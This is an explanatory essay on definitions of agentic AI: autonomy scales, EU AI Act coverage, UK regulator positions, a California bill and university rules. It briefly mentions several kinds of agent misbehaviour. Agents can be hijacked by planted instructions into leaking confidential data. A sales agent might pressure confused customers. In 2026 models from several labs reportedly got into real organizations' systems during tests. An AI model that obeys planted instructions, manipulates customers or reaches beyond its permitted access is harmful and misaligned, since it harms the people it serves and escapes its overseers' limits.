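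Stan Franklin and Art Graesser proposed a narrower definition in their 1996 paper "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?". They defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program takes in data and produces payments, but it isn't an agent because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and it runs once and stops. A spell-checker run on a finished document isn't an agent for the same reasons, though they thought one that corrects words as a person types might be.

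The requirement that actions affect later input amounts to a loop, and it predates Anthropic's version by almost thirty years. The meeting chatbot does not satisfy it, because what the chatbot writes becomes input only if the employee types something more. The meeting agent does, because moving the catch-up changes the calendar that it could read next. The agent less clearly satisfies the condition that an agent act over time, since it stops after seven runs of the model.

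Sapkota and colleagues date the term "AI agent" to 1998, which is late given these two definitions. They do describe many older examples, including software agents in air traffic control simulations. The ICO also mentions software that tracks a shop's stock and orders more when it runs low.

Reinforcement learning has produced agents that learn tasks but not language. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Its neural network took in the last few frames and estimated the future score for each possible joystick action. The program usually chose the action with the highest estimate, and the resulting frames became the next input. It reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the games.

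The Atari program runs the same kind of loop as the meeting agent, but it controls a joystick instead of a calendar. Yet it isn't generative AI under either of the main definitions. It didn't learn the distribution of its data, because it only needed to learn which actions lead to high scores, and it doesn't produce content. The same goes for a driverless taxi, which only has to get its passengers to their destination.

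*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. That definition may suit guidance about new products, but it leaves out the Atari program, most stock-ordering software and any other agent that works without an LLM. Sapkota and colleagues describe generative AI as a precursor to AI agents. This fits the LLM-based products that followed ChatGPT, but not agents in general.

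Agentic AI and generative AI therefore overlap, and neither contains the other:

| | Produces content for people | Doesn't produce content for people |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts in a loop** | Meeting agent that writes the invitation | Atari player, driverless taxi |
| **Doesn't act in a loop** | Chatbot without tools, image generator | Spam filter that only returns a label |

An agent built on an LLM can also belong in the top right-hand box. Suppose the council's LLM opens each incoming e-mail, searches for the resident's earlier messages and moves everything to the right case file. It generates text at every step, but only as tool calls that other software reads. The European Commission exempts messages that pass only between machines from its marking rule, so none of this agent's output would need marking.

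## Agentic AI defined by degree of autonomy

People can supervise a program that runs in a loop closely, loosely or not at all, so many researchers treat "agentic" as a matter of degree, with no single point at which a system becomes an agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) places systems on a "sliding scale". *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes a similar spectrum based on how a system chooses its actions, how well it models their results and how far it can adapt.

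Autonomy scales are older than LLMs. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Liu, Saxena and Asthana trace them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known descendant grades driving automation from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the car never needs a driver. Most scales for AI agents have four to six levels, but they differ in what they measure.

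### Who decides whether an action happens

The OECD's 2026 paper on agentic AI, as PPC Land describes it, has four levels of "action autonomy":

- **No action autonomy:** the system recommends, and only a person can act.
- **Low:** the system proposes an action and carries it out if a person approves.
- **Medium:** the system acts unless a person stops it.
- **High:** the system acts with no human involvement.

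OECD (2021) slides on classifying AI systems listed these levels, alongside the engineering phrases human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The scale therefore predates today's LLM agents, and it works just as well for software that trades shares. It doesn't take into account what the action is, so a thermostat has high action autonomy, while a program that deletes a customer database after one click of approval has low action autonomy.

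### What the user does

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate their five levels with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared.

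| Level | User's role | What happens | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and reads, and the agent suggests searches or summarizes a report on request | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, and the two divide the work | The user can edit the agent's work or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks which literature to explore further | The user can request changes but may not be able to take over |
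| 4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments, and stops for passwords or sign-off | The user approves consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent writes the whole report alone | The user has activity logs and an emergency off switch |

The level 4 user is called an "approver" but approves only consequential actions. Feng and colleagues list approval before every action as a control at level 1. They also worry that a disengaged approver will take less care and approve actions by mistake. The agent then becomes more independent in practice, but its level stays the same because the level describes its design.

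Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. In practice, agency depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for advice has more agency and less autonomy. (The OECD instead uses "agency" to mean the capacity to form goals independently.) *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives autonomy and agency separate five-level scales. It treats reversibility as part of agency because a person's approval doesn't make a deletion easier to undo.

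### What the model controls

Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much the model controls the path a program takes. At the lowest level, the software prints the model's output. At the next, the output determines which of two branches that a programmer wrote will run. Above that, the model chooses a tool and its inputs. In a "multi-step agent", one level higher, the model decides whether to continue for another step. In a "fully autonomous agent", the highest level, the model creates new code and the system runs it.

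Mitchell and colleagues base their argument against building fully autonomous agents on a review of products, industry surveys and research. They considered how values such as accuracy, privacy and safety fare as people hand over control. Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, but more autonomy can magnify them. For example, a chatbot's mistake produces a wrong sentence, but a multi-step agent may base its next ten actions on the mistake. If each step goes right 99% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a 50-step task goes entirely right only about 61% of the time. Agents are also targets for hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions that make the agent leak confidential information. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks grow as users give up control, and that systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits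 and risks.

This is a good reason to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but it doesn't measure how fast. Errors also don't always accumulate. For example, a coding agent can run tests and fix what it broke. Feng and colleagues are wary of level 5 too, but think it may be justified inside a closed simulation, or where the material is so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse.

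It also isn't clear which systems Mitchell and colleagues oppose. Their table puts any system whose model creates and executes new code at the top level, but their introduction refers to code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run scripts, so the table's wording would rule out ordinary commercial products. The introduction's wording would allow them if they stay inside a restricted test environment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is true only if "fully autonomous" is defined narrowly. In June 2025, Feng and colleagues had already put two research systems at level 5: Voyager, which explores the game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research.

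### Four dimensions instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think a single scale is not enough, so they grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction, and they adapt its levels from the scale for driving automation. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical or reached only through people. Goal complexity runs from a single direct goal to many subgoals that the agent has to balance, and generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle.

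| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, text only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo and Claude as equally autonomous, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a board and Claude can operate a computer. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat the two systems alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile particular setups rather than models, and they recommend reassessing an agent when its tools or deployment change.

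The efficacy grades don't fit some software agents. In a "mediated" environment, people must turn the agent's output into real effects, and in a "physical" one the agent handles tangible objects. An agent that directly transfers money or erases a company's records fits neither description. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the environment of Claude's computer use as primarily mediated, with some capacity for direct effects. They accept that the grades are rough and that researchers still need to choose and validate measures for all four dimensions.

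### A checklist that sets a threshold

Bommarito and colleagues turn the same ideas into a test that sorts systems into three categories. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a system has "minimal agency" if it pursues a goal, perceives its environment and can act on it. A system that lacks any of these is non-agentic. A system with all three is an "agentic system" if it also perceives and acts repeatedly (iteration), changes its behavior in response to feedback (adaptation) and has a defined stopping condition (termination).

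A stopping condition is a sensible requirement for an agent but an odd part of the definition. The meeting agent described earlier stops when it has booked the meeting or run the model 20 times. If a developer removed both conditions, the agent would need more supervision, yet its classification would drop from "agentic system" to "minimal agency". Software that watches a computer network indefinitely would also miss the threshold because it has no stopping condition.

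Liu and colleagues use the checklist to tell organizations how agentic their tools are, adjusting for properties that don't apply. A knowledge assistant that can't act on anything can still achieve minimal agency if it has a goal and perceives its environment. For such a tool, the adjustment removes the requirement that it can act, which is the condition that most distinguishes agents from chatbots.

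### One coding assistant in three settings

Suppose a company uses one coding assistant, with one underlying model, in three ways:

- **Suggesting:** the assistant displays a possible edit, and the programmer copies it into the file or ignores it.
- **Editing after approval:** the assistant works through a task in a loop, but the software asks the programmer before every edit or command.
- **Running unattended:** the programmer assigns a bug in the evening. The assistant edits a separate copy of the code and runs tests until they pass or it reaches a limit.

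None of the scales' creators rated this assistant, so the placements below follow from their descriptions and from the systems they did rate.

| Scale | Suggesting | Editing after approval | Running unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, action autonomy | None | Low | High, or medium if someone is ready to stop it |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 1 | Approval as at level 1, planning as at level 3 or 4 | Level 4 if it can stop to ask for help, otherwise 5 |
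| Mitchell and colleagues | Bottom level | Multi-step agent or higher | Fully autonomous, unless the separate copy counts as a constraint |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bommarito and colleagues | Non-agentic | Agentic system | Agentic system |

Every scale puts suggesting at the bottom, and none ranks editing after approval above running unattended. The scales differ on how close editing after approval is to each of the other two. On the OECD's scale it is close to suggesting, because a person still decides whether each edit happens. On the checklist it is equivalent to running unattended, because the software has the same six properties whether or not a person must approve each edit.

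In Feng and colleagues' level 1, the user both plans the work and approves each action. An assistant that makes its own plan but asks permission for every step fits only the second half of that description. Mitchell and colleagues expect user input to fall as the model controls more of the program, but an approval prompt adds user input without changing what the model chooses next.

The middle column matters because many tools work as it describes. A company that requires a security review for "agentic" tools would review the approval setting under the checklist, but might not under a rule that starts at medium action autonomy.

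### The objection that autonomy isn't a matter of degree

Osmond and Jego call the use of autonomy levels a fallacy. In their view, an LLM becomes agentic when a developer puts it in a loop with tools. Removing human supervision doesn't make it agentic, since an unsupervised chatbot still only writes text. They contrast a huge, state-of-the-art model used only to generate text, which they say has zero agency, with a smaller, older model that runs in a loop and can write to a database. They criticize the EU AI Act and the NIST risk framework for referring to "varying levels of autonomy" because the phrase puts both systems on one spectrum.

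Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's results give the objection some support. Text-only ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy, just one point below Claude with tools, although only Claude with tools can operate a computer. The criticism of the AI Act is weaker, because the Act uses the phrase as part of its definition of an AI system, not to identify agents.

The main reply is that agents with the same loop can still differ greatly in autonomy. Suppose the unattended assistant makes 60 tool calls in a night: 40 read files, 15 edit them, 4 run tests and 1 publishes the result. Without changing the loop's structure, the company could require approval for all 60 calls, for the 20 that do more than read, for publication only, or for none. It could also, within the same loop, limit the assistant to one folder or give it access to every project, and stop it after 20 runs of the model or after 2,000.

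Osmond and Jego define autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a tool call. Software can require that step for some calls and not others, so autonomy in their sense also comes in degrees. The permissions they want regulators to examine can be tight or loose as well.

The two positions are compatible if the loop separates agents from other systems and the scales apply only to agents. *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted* (2025) similarly proposes minimum requirements for being an agent and a multidimensional spectrum above them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also accept that adding tools, reasoning or memory can cause a "phase shift" in an agent's profile. Some cases at the bottom remain marginal, such as a chatbot that runs one web search before answering.

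### Where a policy should draw the line

Ranking systems by autonomy doesn't determine which ones should be regulated. The OECD says classifying systems by level of autonomy could help with future governance, but it sets no cutoff among its four levels. Osmond and Jego warn that defining agentic AI as level 4 or 5 would create a safe harbor for level 3 agents, which already run in a loop and use tools.

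Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent and evidence of its behavior to an outside body, which would test the agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate. Someone would still have to decide which levels to allow in which settings, for example that hospitals may use only agents certified at level 3 or below.

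The proposed test also has trouble with the approval setting. The evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, and if it reaches the required score, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, the evaluator adds the involvement typical of level 4, such as approving and rejecting actions, then that of level 3, and so on until the agent succeeds. A good coding assistant that asks before every edit would stall in the first round and probably succeed in the next, which suggests level 4, but the list of controls would put the approval requirement at level 1. The evaluator would have to notice the mismatch when reading the logs.

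Liu and colleagues treat autonomy levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high. They also score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve other dimensions, including the sensitivity of its data and whether its actions can be undone. Level 5 or a single score of 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier. Under these rules, the unattended assistant is high risk if nobody oversees it in real time. The assistant that only suggests edits is also high risk if it reads regulated data, so its autonomy level may make no difference.

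These cutoffs are judgments, and another organization could reasonably move level 4 into the high tier. A policy can avoid some disputes over cutoffs by naming the required control instead of a level. With a rule such as "A person must approve any command that publishes code", a programmer knows what to do without anyone having to agree on whether the assistant is at level 3 or level 4.

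## Agents treated as ordinary AI systems under existing law

Legislators don't have to choose among these definitions if existing rules already cover agents. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for them, and UK regulators apply the same financial, privacy and consumer law to an agent as to other software that does the same job. The main argument for this approach is that a law written for today's agents would soon be out of date. Critics mostly accept that existing law covers agents, but they doubt that duties designed for products with a fixed use will work for software that chooses its own next step.

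### What the AI Act requires of agents

The European Commission gives the official EU position in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the Act. It acknowledges that people use "AI agent" inconsistently and that the Act doesn't define the term. It describes only what most people agree on, which is that an agent processes input from its environment and takes actions, such as function calls, that may affect that environment.

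The Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system in Article 3(1) and a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model in Article 3(63) sufficient to cover agents. An agent typically contains a GPAI model, and it counts as a system because it usually has some kind of interface. An agent without such a model, like the Atari player, would fall under Article 3(1) alone.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, describe the lack of a definition of agents as deliberate. In their account, the EU's legislators wrote Article 3(1) in technology-neutral terms so that they wouldn't have to revise it each time AI system designs changed.

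Being an AI system brings few duties by itself, since a spam filter is one too. Most of the duties come from other parts of the Act:

| Part of the Act | When it affects an agent | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b), prohibitions | It manipulates people harmfully or exploits their vulnerabilities | Since February 2, 2025 |
| Article 50, transparency | It interacts with people or generates content | Since August 2, 2026 |
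| Chapter III, high-risk systems | Its intended use is in a listed area, such as recruitment, or it is part of a regulated product | From December 2, 2027 for listed areas and August 2, 2028 for products |
| Article 51, systemic risk | The GPAI model inside it poses systemic risk | Already in force |

None of these depends on whether a system acts. If the council program that looks up accounts and issues refunds chats with residents, they must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, but its power to pay out money adds no duties. A second program that only scored people's eligibility for housing benefit would be high-risk, because the Act lists access to essential public benefits as a high-risk area. The stricter treatment makes sense, since a wrong score could cause someone to lose their home. But the Act has no equivalent threshold for how much money or data an agent can access.

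The prohibitions may matter more for agents than for chatbots. The Commission says that complying with them may require safeguards in an agent's design. For example, a sales agent rewarded for completed orders could pressure confused customers without being instructed to.

Autonomy does have a legal effect at the model level. When the Commission decides whether to designate a GPAI model as posing systemic risk, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use can be decisive. The provider of a designated model must consider autonomous capabilities and agentic use when managing its risks. This duty, like the other GPAI duties, applies whether or not a customer builds an agent with the model.

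In April 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, similarly said that EU rules cover AI agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026). She added that the Commission's AI Office was still assessing the new risks. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

### Why "autonomy" in Article 3(1) doesn't identify agents

The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in the Act's definition of an AI system does not provide a test for agents. Recital 12 explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition, a system that needs a person to enter its input by hand still has that independence if it generates the output itself, without a person controlling or exactly specifying the result.

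The autonomy condition excludes only systems that people operate manually throughout, so it covers both a chatbot that answers a typed question and a coding agent that works unattended all night. The Commission adds that the reference to autonomy emphasizes a system's ability to interact with its external environment, which sounds closer to agency, but its examples include an expert system that only returns a recommendation.

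Nannini and colleagues write that the phrase covers the range from agents that need confirmation for every action to fully autonomous ones. They are right, but it also covers a chatbot without tools. To separate agents from such chatbots, legislators would need another condition, such as whether software executes the model's output as an action.

The level of autonomy matters more once a system is regulated. The Commission calls it an important consideration when providers design human oversight or reduce risks. A hiring tool that rejects applicants automatically should have stronger safeguards than one that ranks them for a recruiter, although the Act classes both as high-risk.

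### The UK regulators' joint position

The UK leaves most AI regulation to sector regulators. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the communications regulator Ofcom.

DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes standard generative AI, which responds to queries and creates outputs, from agentic systems, which assess goals, plan workflows and carry out actions. The AI Act doesn't make this distinction. Under the forum's account, an assistant that only retrieves information from the web isn't an agent, because an agent uses that information in a loop of planning and acting to finish a multi-step task. The forum doesn't require an agent to use an LLM, and it includes recommender systems among the technologies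 that can underlie one. It cites Sapkota and colleagues and, like them, reserves "agentic AI" for systems of several agents.

These distinctions have no legal effect. All four regulators agree that existing regimes cover agents, and that a company remains responsible for complying with the law however autonomous its software is. One shopping assistant could raise questions for the ICO on personal data, the FCA on payments, Ofcom on online safety and the CMA on consumer protection.

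The forum presents the paper as a basis for debate, not as policy. The CMA had already issued practical guidance on March 9 for businesses that use agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). The four regulators later explained how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers, in DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on October 30. They wrote to ministers about the same products on November 16.

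Businesses have supported the lack of a separate category for agents. The law firm Wiggin reports that they asked the regulators not to adopt a binary "agentic/non-agentic" model, and to base duties on what a system does and how autonomous it is. Existing law can still work poorly for agents, though. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarizes a blog post in which the forum said that agents blur liability, consent and user control.

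### The Mills Review and the FCA's expectations

The FCA asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. In *The Mills Review*, Mills (2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the regulatory framework "remains sound". Firms wanted to know how existing rules apply to AI, and none proposed changing the regime that holds senior managers accountable for what happens in their area.

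The review's conclusion is not fully settled, because its seven recommendations include adapting regulatory frameworks as models become more autonomous. Another recommendation concerns the perimeter, which separates activities that need FCA authorization from those that don't. Around 26% of the people surveyed trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realize they would have no formal route to compensation. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months.

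Mills describes autonomy through five roles, which have the same names as the five levels proposed by Feng and colleagues. The DRCF, which includes the FCA, has its own five-level scale, which the law firm Ashurst summarizes. The two scales use some of the same words for different things.

| Level | DRCF's name for the AI | Mills's name for the role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Assistant | Collaborator |
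| 3 | Operator | Consultant |
| 4 | Collaborator | Approver |
| 5 | Autonomous actor | Observer |

On the DRCF's scale, an "operator" is software in the middle of the range, but for Mills it is a person using AI as a tool. A "collaborator" is largely theoretical for the DRCF but only one step above the bottom for Mills, so a bank that described its assistant as "at the collaborator level" could mean either an ordinary product or one that hardly exists.

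Mills also changes the meaning of the third role, the consultant. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is a user whom the agent asks for advice while it does most of the work. In the review, the consultant is the AI, which recommends options for a person to choose from. The review therefore places a system that only recommends above one that plans and acts with a person, although the OECD's scale would give the recommending system no action autonomy. These differences don't affect a firm's legal duties while the scales remain explanatory, but they would if a regulator attached a rule to a level.

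The FCA published its expectations on November 23, 2026, on a web page called *Our approach to Agentic AI*. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports what it expects of different companies:

- **Technology providers and social media platforms** should work out whether their agents do anything that needs authorization, such as providing payment services, arranging credit or giving financial advice. Calling themselves technology providers doesn't exempt them. Providers should also give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information, with safeguards to support them.
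- **Regulated firms** should understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks the systems create and what controls they need, both in real time and under stress. Responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even if another company supplied the AI.
- **Firms whose customers use agents** should be able to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders.

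Under the existing approach, arranging a loan needs authorization whether an employee, a website or an agent does it. The strength of this approach is that no one has to decide whether the software is agentic. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that a product can also start to need authorization later, if a company adds transactions to an app that at first only displayed information.

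The third group is different because a bank can't establish that it is dealing with an agent without some idea of what an agent is. If a phone's software fills in a saved password and the customer presses "pay", most people wouldn't say that an agent made the payment. But if the customer tells the software on Monday to pay any bill under £100, and it pays one on Thursday, the bank has to know whose instruction it received and whether the limit applied.

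Mills discusses a verifiable "Agent ID" that would show who is acting, for whom and with what authority. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes the review's finding that the UK doesn't currently define agent identity. The FCA's advice to consumers, as Business Quarter describes it, focuses on permission rather than identity. People can approve each transaction or let an agent work within limits they set beforehand. O'Hanlon (2026) reported a week later, in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, that the FCA had again called for clear limits on agents in its examples of good and poor practice.

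### The case for treating agents separately

Critics of the AI Act's approach start with a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use that its provider intends. The Commission's guidelines give the example of an assistant meant to help one department of a company with certain tasks. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on this purpose, so a provider can normally determine its status before selling it.

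That works well for software that only ranks job applicants, but less well for the meeting agent, which has access to e-mail and calendars. If an employee tells it, "Read the applications for the clerk's job and book interviews with the best five," the agent is now selecting job candidates, a high-risk use, although its code and permissions are the same as when it arranged a budget meeting. Its provider can prohibit recruitment in the instructions for use, which may move the responsibility to the employer but won't stop the agent from carrying out the request.

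The Act also assigns duties by role. Broadly, a provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. On a strict reading, a small employer could become a provider, and have to write technical documentation, because one employee asked an agent to screen job applications.

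Agents involve more companies than most software does. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's GPAI model, the model and the system are regulated separately, and each has its own provider. The tools may come from a third company. If the agent sends a payment to the wrong person, the cause could be the model's choice, the agent's permissions, a faulty tool or the customer's instruction.

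Nannini and colleagues report a view among legal scholars that the Act assumes discrete products, static risk profiles and fixed roles, and that agents strain all of these assumptions. But they don't conclude that agents need a category of their own. They sort agents into nine kinds of use and list the laws that each one's actions bring into play:

| Agent | Some of its actions | Laws it may trigger |
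|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Retrieves orders, pays refunds | Article 50, data protection law |
| Recruitment | Screens and ranks applicants | High-risk rules, data protection law on automated decisions |
| Coding | Runs tests, commits code | Article 50, and the Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into digital products |
| Accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | Data protection law, and the high-risk rules if it assesses creditworthiness |

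Most of these agents share the same basic design, an LLM that calls tools, but their legal position differs because they work in different fields, take different actions and affect different people's rights. Nannini and colleagues therefore tell providers to begin by listing an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, rather than by classifying its architecture. The best argument against a separate category for agents is that two agents with identical code can need quite different rules.

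Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the essential requirements of the EU AI Act if their behavior drifts in ways that can't be traced. A provider must assess a high-risk system before selling it, and a "substantial modification" can require a new assessment. Suppose a recruitment agent saves notes on which candidates managers liked, and after six months it favors graduates of one college. The provider may have expected the agent to adapt, but not in this way. If the provider can't trace how the behavior changed, it can't tell whether the system is still the one it assessed. On this view, the Act's general rules are strict enough to keep some agents off the market, but providers lack guidance on which ones. The paper reported that the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

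A different gap became apparent in 2026, when AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into real organizations' systems during tests, before some of the models were on sale. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission said in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement.

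Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts haven't settled how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model still being tested by its developer. The Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, but an agent can do damage before anyone sells it. A legal definition of "agent" wouldn't solve this, because the uncertainty is about when the law starts to apply.

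### Guidance written for agents

Some governments have kept their general laws and added guidance for agents. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organizations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, for instance by restricting which tools it can use, and to make people meaningfully accountable for it. The framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

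In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its subjects include security, agents' identities and ways for agents from different companies to work together. Companies can adopt technical standards like these without waiting for a statute.

South Korea's privacy regulator plans to publish a guide to agentic AI and personal data by the end of 2026. Choi (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, describes the survey behind it. Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, asked 15 organizations that develop or use AI which legal questions about agents were unclear. They could choose more than one:

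| Unclear question | Organizations |
|---|---|
| The status and responsibility of each company involved | 8 |
| How much of a user's authority an AI can receive | 7 |
| The purposes for which an agent may use information it creates or combines | 6 |
| How long to keep conversation records and long-term memory | 6 |

The survey is small, but the most common answer matches the European concern about blurred roles. The organizations generally required a person to approve payments, changes to personal data, transfers to outsiders and changes to permissions. Some used a separate system to control access to personal data so that the model couldn't grant itself permission. Kim wants the guide to state which tasks an agent may complete without approval and how developers, service companies and tool suppliers share responsibility.

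A loose definition does less harm in guidance like this than in a statute. A company unsure whether its product is an agent can follow the advice anyway, without risking a fine for guessing wrong.

### Statutory definitions

No country had enacted a comprehensive statute on AI agents as of 2026, according to Forkast's *What is agent compliance*. California's existing statutes define AI and generative AI, and SB 1106, a narrower bill that the state Senate passed 39–0, would add a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence".

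The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, sets out a definition with three conditions. The AI must be "stochastic", meaning that its output involves chance, and it must be able to do all of the following:

- pursue objectives that are abstract or take several steps, by breaking up or delegating tasks
- take actions, such as running code externally, using tools or making purchases
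- reach outside its own network or command environment, or the user's

The last condition would exclude a council's refund program if the payment system were on the same network. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, objected to this condition and to the word "stochastic", which would exempt agents that follow fixed rules. But its proposal covers only AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents", so it would leave out every agent that works alone.

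The committee called the bill's definition "neither simple nor broad". It argued that a durable definition describes what a system does, and that legislators can more easily narrow a broad term later than widen a narrow one. It suggested covering systems of "one or more agents" that can break down tasks, adapt and take actions toward complex objectives. "One or more" avoids the dispute over counting agents, but the suggested text doesn't explain what an agent is.

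The bill would create few duties. It would require the state's Office of Emergency Services to consider agentic AI when it makes recommendations about threats to critical infrastructure, and the committee proposed adding agents to an annual inventory of state systems. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives September 30 as the governor's deadline for signing bills. Ordinary bills signed by then take effect on January 1, 2027, so the definition would not be in force in December 2026 even if he signed the bill.

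A Texas law that took effect on January 1, 2026, defines an AI system in the state's *Business and Commerce Code*. The wording is close to the OECD's but doesn't mention autonomy, so no phrase in the definition could seem to single out agents.

A much older US federal law, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, does define software that acts alone. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a computer program or other automated means that initiates an action, or responds to electronic records, without a person reviewing it at the time. A contract isn't invalid merely because such a program helped form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. The definition covers both the council's refund program and a ten-line script that orders printer paper every month.

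## Rules that separate agentic tools from other generative tools

Financial regulators can often apply existing law to software without deciding whether it is an agent, but a university that allows chatbots has to tell students whether they may also let software log in and submit their homework. Employers and online shops face similar questions. These organizations' rules identify agents by different features, such as what the tool does, whose login it uses or how much authority it has. As a result, a single chatbot subscription can include some features that count as agents and others that don't.

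### Acting, continuing and calling functions

The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated in August 2026, describes agentic AI as tools that can "act on your behalf, not just answer questions or generate output". It adds that an agent, unlike generative AI, may continue working after the user's initial instruction, for example by organizing files or updating code.

A tool can fit one of those two descriptions but not the other. A chatbot that spends ten minutes on a long report keeps working after the first instruction but changes nothing outside the conversation. An assistant that sends one e-mail on request does act outside the conversation, but it doesn't keep working afterward. Acting is the more useful criterion, because a user can throw away a bad report but can't take back a message that someone has read.

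Vermont allows agents under certain conditions. People doing university work should use approved tools and university-managed accounts, give an agent only the files and applications it needs, and remove its access when the task is done. A person has to review high-impact actions, such as changes to data, messages to outsiders and financial transactions. Under the guidance, an agent's actions count as those of the person who authorized it, so a professor is responsible if their agent shares a confidential file.

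The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the risks of agents, defines agents as autonomous systems "capable of acting, planning, reasoning, and calling external functions", such as web services, other software or system commands. This is close to the engineers' definitions based on tool calls. It suits a security office because every outside connection gives an attacker another way in.

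Minnesota doesn't ban agents either. Its information security team reviews a vendor's product before anyone uses it with university data, and may recommend against using an agent at all. The team must repeat the review when the use changes significantly and whenever the product changes, particularly when the vendor releases a new model version. Repeating the review makes sense because an update can add function calls to a tool that the university approved without them. But AI companies update their products so often that reviewers could easily fall behind.

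### Logins and browsers

The University of Iowa's *Awareness of Agentic AI*, written for faculty, contrasts the "back and forth" of a chatbot with an agent that takes instructions and then acts independently. Iowa's rule, however, is against sharing a login. Some agents ask students for their credentials so that they can enter the course site and do the coursework. Handing them over violates the university's policy on acceptable use of technology, even if the student only wants the agent to check deadlines.

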